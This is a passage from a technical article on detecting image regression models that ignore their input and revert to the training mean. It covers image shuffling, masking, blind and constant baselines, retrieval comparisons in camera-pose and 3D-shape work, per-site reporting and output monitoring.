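The two models in the middle have the same ordinary MAE, but shuffling distinguishes them. An error that stays the same after shuffling doesn't always mean collapse, though. In the last row, the outputs vary widely but are unrelated to the photograph's label, so the developer should also check their spread.

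The size of the rise has a simple meaning. With its own image, each case has an expected squared error of

$$\text{MSE}_{\text{own}} = \text{Var}(Y) + \text{Var}(\hat{Y}) - 2\,\text{Cov}(\hat{Y}, Y),$$

if the predictions are right on average. Shuffling removes the covariance and leaves the other terms alone. It follows that

$$\frac{\text{MSE}_{\text{shuffled}} - \text{MSE}_{\text{own}}}{2\,\text{Var}(Y)} = \frac{\text{Cov}(\hat{Y}, Y)}{\text{Var}(Y)} = \text{slope}.$$

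The slope of predictions against true ages is $(337.5 - 112.5)/450 = 0.5$ for the best age model. For the picture-only model of question difficulty, the slope is about 0.62, close to its $R^2$ of about 0.60, so that model shrinks its predictions by roughly the right amount.

If the image is the model's only input, shuffling the images measures the same thing as the slope. In that case, the developer can shuffle the stored predictions instead of running the model again. If the model also takes text or metadata, the test adds new information because it shows how much the model relies on the image when those inputs are available.

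Shuffling images only within a group also adds information. In the earlier example of two webcams in different climates, swapping photographs taken by the same camera keeps the information about which camera was used but removes the information about that day's weather. The table gives the RMSE in °C.

| Prediction | Own photograph | Another from the same camera | Any other photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
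| Camera's mean | 6.0 | 6.0 | 15.4 |
| Sky and camera | 3.8 | 7.6 | 16.0 |
| Sky only | 5.0 | 9.8 | 17.2 |

Ordinary shuffling shows that all three models depend on the photograph. Only swapping photographs taken by the same camera shows that the first model gets no information from the photograph except which camera took it.

The shuffle should leave no case with its own image, and averaging over several shuffles is more reliable than using one. Chen and colleagues used a single fixed shuffle of this kind, so their results depend partly on which images happened to be paired with which questions.

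Another control is to shuffle the labels before training. *Inferring continuous cognitive traits from limited neuroimaging data* (2026) did this with a network that predicts scores on a mental rotation test from MRI scans. With the true scores, the error fell on both training and test data. With shuffled scores, the training error kept falling while the test error drifted toward chance, which usually indicates memorisation. This result suggests that the test data had not leaked into training. But shuffling also breaks any link between the scores and scanner or site cues, so the result can't rule out a shortcut, contrary to the study's claim.

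### Masking, noise and blur

Masking covers the part of the image that should matter and leaves the rest visible. If an age model's predictions still follow the true ages when a grey rectangle hides every face, the model is using the background, the clothes or some property of the file. The rectangle needs to be the same size in every photograph, because a mask that follows the outline of the head would itself reveal whether the person is a child.

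The choice of filler also matters. Some developers fill the gap with a generative model, which generates content to match the surroundings. Picard and colleagues describe a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. When a generative model replaces the dog, it adds more snow, which strengthens the cue the classifier uses.

Even a tiny amount of information left in a masked image can affect a model's accuracy. Karahan and Şanlıöz (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Micro-Doppler Spectrogram Classification from the DIAT-μSAT JPEG Archive*, studied a classification task in which a model identifies six kinds of small flying target from images of radar signals. They masked the centre of each image, leaving a border, and widened the mask step by step. The table gives the balanced accuracy of two classifiers, one built on hand-designed edge features and the other on a ResNet.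 Chance accuracy is 16.67%.

| Mask | Edge features | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Centre only | 67.4% | 69.5% |
| 2 pixels wider | 59.9% | 53.9% |
| 4 pixels wider | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 8 pixels wider | 16.7% | 16.7% |

The accuracy in the third row could be mistaken for weak skill, but it comes from telling one class apart from the rest. With that mask, five of the six classes were completely white, and only the images of a mechanical bird still had a few coloured pixels, about 0.2% of the picture. The classifiers could separate the bird from the white images and put all the white images in one class, so they got two of the six classes right. With the widest mask, every image was white and accuracy fell to chance, as expected.

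Karahan and Şanlıöz don't treat the 67% to 70% in the first row as proof of a shortcut, because the border may contain part of the real radar signal. When they also tested removing the outermost 2, 4 or 8 pixels of the signal area, the ResNet's accuracy was between 87% and 91%, compared with 89% for the full area. The border contains enough information to identify many targets, but a classifier doesn't need it to reach about the same accuracy.

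Graded tests replace the single blank with a series. *Seeing without Looking* mixes each image $I$ with random noise $N$ in increasing proportions,

$$I' = (1 - p)\,I + p\,N,$$

with $p$ at 0.5, 0.75 and 1. It also blacks out the top half of the image, then three quarters, then all of it. The amount of information lost need not match the area covered. On a portrait, the first step would remove the eyes and forehead, which may matter more for age than everything below them.

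For a regression model, it is useful to plot error against the strength of the blur or noise, with the constant's error as a horizontal line. If the model reverts to the mean as the signal degrades, its error rises toward the line and levels off, but if it keeps reacting to the damaged signal, its error crosses the line. In the age example, if the damage adds independent noise with variance $v$ to the cue and the model keeps its slope of 0.5, its squared error is $112.5 + 0.25v$. This exceeds the constant's 225 when $v$ is above 450, which corresponds to a noise SD of about 21 years.

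A collapsed model's curve is flat and lies on the line from the start. The result can depend on the kind of damage. Blur and speckled noise had opposite effects on Kang and colleagues' age model, so plotting a curve for each kind of damage is better than running a single test.

### Blind baselines

The tests so far alter the images given to a trained model. A blind baseline is a separate predictor that a developer builds without the images. The simplest one predicts the same number for every image. In scikit-learn, a widely used software library, *sklearn.dummy.DummyRegressor* can predict the training mean, the median, another quantile or any chosen number, so a developer can choose the constant that suits the error measure.

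A model can depend on its images and still be less accurate than a constant prediction. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) asked models to count the blocks of each colour in pictures of small structures. Across 12 open-weight models, the average error was 0.80 blocks per colour, compared with 0.69 for always predicting each colour's mean count. Five of the models, including the two strongest, did better than this constant baseline. The baseline had the advantage of using the true average counts, while the models had no training on the task.

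The same study found that constant answers can earn high scores. When the images were missing, one model scored 100% on a multiple-choice version by always picking the third option, which was always correct because the layout never changed.

A second blind baseline is the same network trained from the start with every image replaced by the same blank one. If the image is its only input, the network can only learn to predict a constant, which should match the training mean. If it doesn't match, the cause is in the training procedure, such as weight decay applied to the last bias.

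If the network also receives text or metadata, training it on blank images measures how well those inputs predict the target by themselves. Showing blanks to a network trained on real images can give a very different result. In the study of question difficulty, the model that used both picture and text had an RMSE of 0.94 when white canvases replaced the pictures, while a language model trained on the text alone reached 0.52. The first model had learned to rely on the picture and predicted poorly without it, even though the text contained nearly everything needed for the prediction.

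Such a baseline gives a stricter version of $R^2$:

$$R^2_{\text{beyond blind}} = 1 - \frac{\text{MSE}_{\text{model}}}{\text{MSE}_{\text{blind}}}.$$

The best model with pictures had about 63% less squared error than a constant prediction, but only about 8% less than the text-only model. With 145 test questions, the 8% difference was within the margin of error. The text-only baseline isn't entirely image-free, because its text was a checked transcription of what was printed in the picture.

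Metadata can also provide an image-free baseline. In the webcam example, predicting each camera's mean temperature from a table gives an RMSE of 6.0°C. The model that combines sky and camera has an $R^2$ of 0.89 against the constant but 0.59 against this table, and the lower figure better measures how much the sky improves its predictions. Karahan and Şanlıöz built a comparable baseline for their radar archive. A decision tree that saw only each file's size in bytes had a balanced accuracy of 44%. The image classifiers never received the file size, so this result describes the archive and doesn't show what those classifiers used.

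### Training on the test set without images

When a benchmark consists of written questions about images, the text alone can give away many of the answers. The usual check is to run an existing model without the images. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* that this detects only what the model already knows. A model trained on similar questions could score much higher, even without the images.

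Brown and colleagues divide the benchmark's own questions into five groups. A language model that never receives an image trains on the text and answers of four groups, then answers the fifth. This repeats until every question has been answered by a model that did not train on it. They recommend the method for auditing a benchmark before release, not for building models for use.

They applied it to VSI-Bench, a set of 5,130 questions about videos of indoor scenes. Many of the answers are numbers, such as the number of chairs or the size of an object. These are scored by mean relative accuracy, which is the share of ten checks that an answer passes. The first check is whether the answer is within 50% of the truth, the next is whether it is within 45%, and so on down to 5%. An answer of 2 when the truth is 3 is off by 33%, so it passes four checks and scores 0.4.

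| Questions | Before training | After training on the other groups |
|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench, numerical | 24.0 | 46.0 |
| VSI-Bench, multiple choice | 25.5 | 39.1 |
| MMStar, multiple choice | 24.2 | 29.5 |

The blind model's score on the numerical questions nearly doubled, because more than half of the counting questions have the answer 2, and objects such as dishwashers vary so little in size that the object's name in the question is enough for a good estimate. The blind model learned a conditional mean, or something close to it, based on the question's wording instead of the image.

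MMStar is a benchmark of questions selected to require the image. Before training, the blind model, which receives no images, did about equally badly on MMStar and on the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench. After training, it did much better on VSI-Bench than on MMStar.

The same patterns can inflate the apparent progress of models that do receive the videos. Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 further questions made from the same templates but with different scenes. Its score on VSI-Bench rose from 36.7 to 57.1 with the videos and from 25.9 to 44.7 without them. The model improved nearly as much without the videos, so the advantage from having them grew by only 1.6 points.

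They then removed the 54% of questions whose answers were easiest to guess from answer statistics. The trained model's blind score fell to 32.0 and its score with the videos to 48.7, so the gap widened from 12.4 points to 16.7. Removing the same number of questions at random left the gap at 12.4.

How the developer divides the questions into groups affects the result, because several questions may concern the same scene. A simpler model based on hand-made features scored 43.0 with random groups and 38.8 when all questions about a scene stayed in one group. Across all questions, the language model's gain fell only from 17.9 points to 17.0. With photographs, the developer can take the same precaution by keeping all pictures of one person or place in one group.

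A low blind score is weaker evidence than a high one, because a better blind model might still find a pattern. Blind baselines also can't detect cues inside the image. For example, if nobody recorded which webcam took each photograph, a baseline built from the available metadata could score no better than a constant prediction while the image model identifies the camera from the skyline.

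## How a model that ignores the image passes for one that generalises

A model that always returns the training mean can have a lower error at a new site than a model that uses the image if the people there are close in age and their average age is near the training mean. In the earlier age example, the training population has a mean age of 40 and an SD of 15. The cue's noise also has an SD of 15, so the best model predicts 40 + 0.5(cue − 40).

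### A site where almost everyone is about 40

Suppose a company runs this model at an office where ages have a mean of 40 and an SD of 5, with photographs as noisy as before. The model misses half of each person's distance from 40 and lets through half of the noise, so its squared error is

$$0.25 \times 5^2 + 0.25 \times 15^2 = 62.5.$$

A model that always predicts 40 has a squared error of only 25. The table compares the two models at the office, in the training population and at a third site where ages have a mean of 60 and an SD of 5.

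| Site | Model | MAE | RMSE | R² | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 40, SD 15 | Always 40 | 12.0 | 15.0 | 0 | undefined |
| Mean 40, SD 15 | Uses the image | 8.5 | 10.6 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Mean 40, SD 5 | Always 40 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 0 | undefined |
| Mean 40, SD 5 | Uses the image | 6.3 | 7.9 | −1.5 | 0.32 |
| Mean 60, SD 5 | Always 40 | 20.0 | 20.6 | −16 | undefined |
| Mean 60, SD 5 | Uses the image | 10.8 | 12.7 | −5.5 | 0.32 |

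The constant's MAE falls from 12.0 to 4.0 at the office, so a developer who looked only at MAE might conclude that the model works even better there. Of the measures in the table, only correlation shows which model uses the picture. But the developer would need about 75 labelled faces to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a correlation of 0.32 from zero. Correlation also ignores scale, so a nearly collapsed network whose outputs all lie between 39.9 and 40.1 could score 0.32 too.

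The constant is a better predictor than the image model at the office. Ages there vary so little that even the best prediction from the cue, 40 + 0.1(cue − 40), has an MAE of 3.8 years, only 0.2 years better than the constant. The image model does badly because its slope of 0.5 suits a population with more varied ages. It will have a larger squared error than the constant at any site with a mean age of 40 and an SD below about 8.7 years.

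At the site with a mean of 60, the constant is off by 20 years on average. The image model predicts 50 on average, so it is also far off, but by only about half as much. With an SD of 5, the image model has a lower squared error than the constant when the site's mean is more than about seven years from 40. A good result at one site may therefore depend more on the ages of the people who work there than on what the model learned.

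### Other tests that a constant passes

Many developers take similar errors on training data and new data as a sign that a model generalises. For a constant equal to the training mean, the difference depends only on the labels:

$$\text{MSE}_{\text{new}} - \text{MSE}_{\text{train}} = (s_{\text{new}}^2 - s_{\text{train}}^2) + (m_{\text{new}} - m_{\text{train}})^2,$$

where $m$ and $s$ are the mean and SD of the labels in each population. If both populations have the same ages, the difference is zero.

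*Inferring continuous cognitive traits from limited neuroimaging data* describes a network that collapsed to the mean. It was trained to predict mental rotation scores from brain scans, but gave nearly everyone a score close to the training mean. Its MAE was 0.848 on the training data and 0.924 on the test data, and this small gap would look healthy on its own. If the standardised scores were roughly normal with an SD of 1, always predicting the mean would give an MAE of about 0.80, in which case the network was no better than a constant even on its training data. A second network, trained on the scans to predict which of two people had the higher score, led to much smaller errors, so the scans did contain usable information.

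Robustness tests can mislead in a similar way. If damage to the photographs adds further noise with an SD of 15 to the cue, the image model's RMSE in the training population rises from 10.6 to 13.0 years, while the constant's stays at 15. A benchmark that ranked models by how little their outputs or errors changed would put the constant first, although it is still less accurate. A fair test also includes changes that should alter the answer, such as swapping in another person's photograph.

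Checks for implausible values don't help either. A rule that rejects ages above 116 would catch a prediction of 340 but never one of 40. Rocha and colleagues warned about such plausible outputs. They regard runaway and constant predictions as the same failure, because in both cases the network fails to compute the relation that produced the labels.

A constant prediction can also give correct averages over many cases. If the average age in an office of 1,000 people is 40, predicting 40 for everyone gives the correct average and the correct total of 40,000 years. It also passes the usual calibration check, since the people with a predicted age of 40 are 40 on average. If one department averages 30 and another of the same size averages 50, the constant predicts 40 for both, and the errors cancel in the overall average. Comparing predicted and actual averages by department would reveal the problem.

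### Constants and nearest neighbours as baselines

Some image regression studies do include a constant baseline. *Nondestructive characterization of laser-cooled atoms using machine learning* (2025) estimates four quantities and starts with a four-parameter model that outputs one fixed value for each. It then tries linear models and finally a convolutional network, so readers can see what each step adds. *DiSciPLE* (2025), which searches for short programs that predict scientific measurements from images, lists the training mean as a baseline alongside ResNets.

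A model can easily beat a constant, though, by recognising which training image a new one resembles and returning something close to that image's label. Testing for this requires a baseline that does the same. In 2019, researchers in two areas of computer vision built such baselines and found that the networks of the time had little or no advantage over them.

### Camera position

A camera-pose model takes a photograph of a known place and estimates where the camera stood and which way it pointed. In *Understanding the Limitations of CNN-based Absolute Camera Pose Regression*, Sattler, Zhou and colleagues (2019) compared such models with a retrieval method that finds the most similar training photograph and returns its recorded pose. No published single-photograph model consistently beat retrieval. On an indoor dataset with bare walls and repeated structures, three networks had median position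 errors between 1.31 and 1.87 metres. The error was 1.08 metres for retrieval and 0.49 metres for a weighted mix of the poses of the two most similar photographs.

Sattler and colleagues start their explanation with the network's last layer, which adds a bias to a weighted sum of learned "base poses". If all the training photographs come from one straight path, the network can fit them with base positions that lie along that path, and its predictions then stay on the path too. To check this, they trained two networks on photographs taken while riding up an escalator and tested them on photographs taken while riding down in another lane. Both networks placed the new photographs on the training path. A method that matches points in the photograph to a three-dimensional model of the scene handled the change well.

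This is weak generalisation rather than collapse to the mean, because the predictions still moved along the path as the image changed. The sideways coordinate is a partial exception. It hardly varied in training, so a nearly constant output was correct, and the error appeared only when the camera changed lanes.

On artificial images of a shopfront, one network's median error fell from 1.07 to 0.33 metres as the training set grew from 203 images to 9,412. But retrieval with interpolation also improved, from 0.89 to 0.38 metres, and the geometric method reached 0.01 metres with only the original images.

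Later models do much better than the 2019 baseline. The table gives the median position error for each scene, averaged over the seven indoor scenes in the 7 Scenes dataset. The first four rows come from results collected by Sattler and colleagues, and the last two come from *Reloc3r* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2024).

| Method | Average position error (metres) |
|---|---|
| PoseNet, original version | 0.44 |
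| Most similar training photograph | 0.26 |
| Mix of the 25 most similar photographs | 0.24 |
| MapNet, a later network | 0.21 |
| Four newer networks trained for each scene | 0.02 to 0.08 |
| Reloc3r, not trained on these scenes | 0.04 |

Reloc3r retrieves ten similar photographs, estimates how the camera moved between each of them and the new one, and combines the estimates, which improves on retrieval alone. Dong and colleagues trained it on about eight million pairs of images.

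The older criticism still applies to many models that estimate a pose directly. *A Guide to Structureless Visual Localization* (2025) left them out of its comparison because earlier work had found that most were not significantly more accurate than retrieval. According to *Video Understanding* (2026), such a model may behave like retrieval unless its training covers the viewpoints densely or supplies strong prior knowledge of the scene.

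### Object shapes

In single-view 3D reconstruction, a network predicts an object's whole shape from one picture. *What Do Single-view 3D Reconstruction Networks Learn?* (Tatarchenko, Richter and colleagues, 2019) compared three leading networks with two baselines that only recognise objects. One baseline retrieves a training shape. The other sorts the training shapes into 500 clusters, uses a classifier to assign the picture to a cluster and returns that cluster's mean shape.

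Each prediction's score was its overlap with the true shape, meaning the volume the two share divided by the volume they cover together. Retrieval had the highest average score and did best in 30 of the 55 object classes. The mean shapes beat two of the three networks.

The cluster method predicts a group mean, like the model that recognises a webcam and returns that webcam's average temperature, but an object's type is a legitimate cue to its shape. The method fails where the average fits no member of the group. For instance, chairs and tables often lose their thin parts because those parts vary in position between examples.

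Similar scores don't prove that the networks worked the same way as the baselines. An "oracle" that looked up the closest training shape for every test shape gives better evidence that the test was weak. It outperformed every other method by a wide margin, so a typical test object had a very similar counterpart in the training set. When Tatarchenko and colleagues asked for shapes oriented as the camera saw them, instead of in a standard position, retrieval lost much of its advantage. The study shows that a method can score well on a reconstruction test by recognising the object. It doesn't show collapse to a single mean, since even the crudest baseline had 500 different outputs.

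The later paper *Fostering Generalization in Single-view 3D Reconstruction* (2021) attributes models' ability to handle new kinds of object to recombining local parts, whether a network or a retrieval method supplies them. In the related task of generating new shapes, *Memorization in 3D Shape Generation* (2025) found that models trained on small datasets often produced near copies of training shapes, while those trained on larger, more varied datasets generalised well.

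### Bar charts

In *Generalization of CNNs on Relational Reasoning with Bar Charts*, Cui, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained convolutional networks to estimate the shorter of two marked bars as a percentage of the longer. To score the networks, they added 0.125 to each error in percentage points, took the base-2 logarithm, and averaged the middle half of the results. A perfect score is −3.

The study's main results don't include a constant baseline, but we can estimate one. If the two bar lengths are independent and evenly spread between 10 and 93, the mean ratio is about 59%, and a model that always answers 59% would score about 4.3.

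| Case | Score | Typical error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Network, familiar charts | about −2.5 | 0.05 |
| People, simpler charts | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| Network, bar outlines one pixel thicker or thinner | about 4.0 | 16 |
| Always 59% (estimate) | about 4.3 | 20 |

The third row covers one type of stacked chart. Slightly darker backgrounds had a similar effect on all five chart types, while moving the title mostly made no difference.

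After these small changes, the network was hardly more accurate than a constant prediction. This is a severe failure to generalise, but it isn't evidence of collapse. Errors of 16 points could come from a constant output, answers that all moved in one direction, or widely scattered answers. Plotting the predictions against the true ratios would distinguish these cases.

The same study shows that a score close to that of a constant prediction is weak evidence that the images are at fault. Haehn and colleagues had scored 3.51 on this kind of task with a VGG19 network and concluded that such networks couldn't do the task. Cui and colleagues got −2.41 from the same architecture with a different optimiser and tuned settings.

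### What to report for each site

A single error pooled over all sites hides most of what matters. For each site, a developer should report:

- the number of cases, and the mean and SD of the true labels;
- the error of the model, of the training mean and of the site's own mean;
- the slope of predictions against labels, and the ratio of their SDs;
- the error in each range of the label.

At the site with a mean age of 60, the squared error is 162.5 for the image model, 425 for the training mean and 25 for the local mean. The image model's error is therefore 62% lower than that of a model that falls back on its training labels, but anyone who knows the local mean can do much better than either. Fifty ages from staff records would be enough to estimate that mean to within about 1.4 years. $R^2$ compares the image model only with the local mean, so it makes the model look worthless.

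The slope is easier to compare between sites than the correlation is. When the spread of ages narrows, the image model's correlation falls from 0.71 to 0.32, but its slope stays at 0.5. The constant prediction has a slope of 0 at every site. But a narrow range of ages makes the slope harder to measure. With 100 labelled people, its 95% margin of error is about 0.1 in the training population and 0.3 at the office.

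The SD ratio needs more careful interpretation. At the office, it is about 1.6 for the image model because the noise in its predictions exceeds the real variation in age. The predictions are therefore more spread out than the true ages, rather than shrunk toward a constant, even though the slope is well below 1.

A constant prediction of 40 produces a recognisable pattern of error by age: zero for 40-year-olds, 10 years for 50-year-olds and 20 for 60-year-olds. The image model's MAE at those ages is 6.0, 7.3 and 10.6 years. The office has very few people near 60, so the overall MAE there barely reflects the errors at that age.

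Comparisons between methods also need the constant as a reference point. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (2026) scores a simple method by how much of a deep network's advantage over a trivial predictor it recovers:

$$\text{strength} = \frac{M_{\text{simple}} - M_{\text{trivial}}}{M_{\text{deep}} - M_{\text{trivial}}},$$

where $M$ is any measure of performance. In the training population, a simple method with an MAE of 10 years would recover (10 − 12)/(8.5 − 12), or 57%, of the image model's advantage. At the office the formula breaks down, because the image model has no advantage over the constant to recover. The constant's own error therefore has to appear next to the score.

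### Monitoring without labels

Once a model is in use, true labels often arrive late or not at all, but the developer can still track its outputs. The most useful quantities are the mean and SD of the outputs and the share very close to the training mean. A fall in the SD may be a sign of collapse or reversion.

In the age example, the outputs have an SD of 10.6 in the training population. In a batch of 200 people, the SD varies by about 0.5 by chance, so an alarm that goes off when it falls below 9.0 would rarely be triggered by accident. The table shows how the alarm would respond in different situations.

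| Situation | Mean output | SD of outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Training population | 40 | 10.6 |
| One camera in ten sends blank frames, and the model returns 40 for them | 40 | 10.1 |
| Office with an age SD of 5 | 40 | 7.9 |
| Everyone is exactly 40 | 40 | 7.5 |
| Blur halves every prediction's distance from 40 | 40 | 5.3 |
| Complete reversion | 40 | 0 |

The office would set off the alarm although nothing is wrong with the model, because the people there really are closer in age. But even if they were all the same age, their faces would differ, and in this example those differences alone give an SD of 7.5. An SD clearly below that points to a problem with the images or the model. A developer can estimate this lower limit from held-out people within a narrow age band, as long as the new photographs are about as noisy as the old ones.

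An alarm on the pooled outputs would probably miss the faulty camera in the second row. A separate alarm for each camera would catch it immediately, because that camera's outputs would have no spread.

A steady average output can come from a stable population or from a model that ignores its input. If the population's average age rises from 40 to 60, the image model's average output rises to 50, which reveals the change, but a collapsed model's average stays at 40.

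Output monitoring also can't detect a model whose predictions depend on the wrong thing, such as which camera took the image. The only direct check is to test the model regularly on a small sample of labelled cases. The sample should cover the full range of labels, because random sampling at a place like the office would include few people of the ages where a constant prediction has the largest error.

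### When a default answer is useful

Falling back to a constant can help if the constant leads to a safe decision. Kang and colleagues showed this with image classifiers that could name a class or abstain. A correct answer scored 1 point, a wrong answer lost 4 and abstaining scored 0. They trained a network with squared error to predict the score for each option, and the system then chose the option with the highest predicted score.

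With ten equally common classes, naming the same class every time averages

$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-4) = -3.5.$$

The optimal constant solution (OCS) is therefore −3.5 for each class and 0 for abstaining, so a network that reverts to it abstains. The network can also abstain without reverting completely. Suppose it predicts 0.9 points for "car" on a clear photograph of a car. If unfamiliar noise moves that prediction a little over a fifth of the way to −3.5, the prediction falls below zero and abstaining becomes the best option.

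On four datasets, the system abstained more often as the images became less familiar. An ordinary classifier trained with cross-entropy almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the right answer in its training data. Both earned similar rewards on familiar images, but the system's advantage grew as the images became less familiar.

Part of that advantage comes from the choice of baseline. A developer could also have an ordinary classifier abstain whenever its confidence is too low, which under these rewards means below 80%. Kang and colleagues included a version of this, calibrated on the unfamiliar images, as an upper limit on performance. They say their own method is probably not better than the leading ones. The experiment is useful because it shows that the training objective determines which output a network reverts to.

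An age model trained on squared error has no such safe default. If a shop uses it to decide who may buy alcohol, a child's badly blurred face could get a prediction near 40 and pass as an adult. The shop could instead train a network to predict the payoff of selling without further checks, with the payoff of asking for identification fixed at 0. Suppose a sale to an adult has a payoff of 1 and a sale to someone under 18 has a payoff of −20. About 7% of the training population is under 18, so selling to everyone has an average payoff of about −0.5, and the shop would ask for identification whenever the network reverts to that average. If a sale to someone under 18 had a payoff of −4 instead, the average would be about +0.6 and the shop would sell without checking.

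### Predicted variance and input checks

Retrieval and geometric methods for locating a camera can show when the evidence is weak. *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Absolute Pose Regression* (2025) points out that when an image is very different from the stored ones, retrieval finds too little similarity and a geometric method finds too few matching points. A model trained with squared error outputs only an estimate, with no indication of how strong the evidence is.

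If a network also predicts a variance, a developer can send uncertain cases to a person. In the age example, the predicted SD is 10.6 years with the cue and 15 without it, so a threshold of 13 would separate the two. This works only if the predicted SD rises when the image becomes uninformative. The ten methods that Gustafsson and colleagues tested often stayed overconfident on unfamiliar images, so the developer needs to test the threshold on the kinds of image damage and change expected in use.

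A predicted variance also can't reveal a change in the population if each photograph looks ordinary. At the site with a mean age of 60, the image model would still predict an SD of 10.6, and its 90% intervals would contain the true age only about 83% of the time. A constant prediction of 40 with an SD of 15 would also reach about 83%, so coverage alone would not distinguish the model that uses the photographs from the one that ignores them.

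Input checks flag unfamiliar images before the model makes a prediction. Simple ones test brightness, sharpness or whether the picture contains a face, and more general ones measure an image's distance from the training data. They can catch a blank frame or a broken camera, but they too miss a change in the ages alone.

Distance from the training data is also an imperfect guide to error. In a test by Rocha and colleagues on an artificial wave pattern, a model that had found the exact rule could answer 56.3% of the distant queries definitively from the training data. Ensembles of neural networks were confidently wrong on those queries, while distance-based methods rated them the most uncertain. No such exact rule exists for guessing age from a face, so a distance check is still useful there, with its threshold based on the errors it catches on labelled images.
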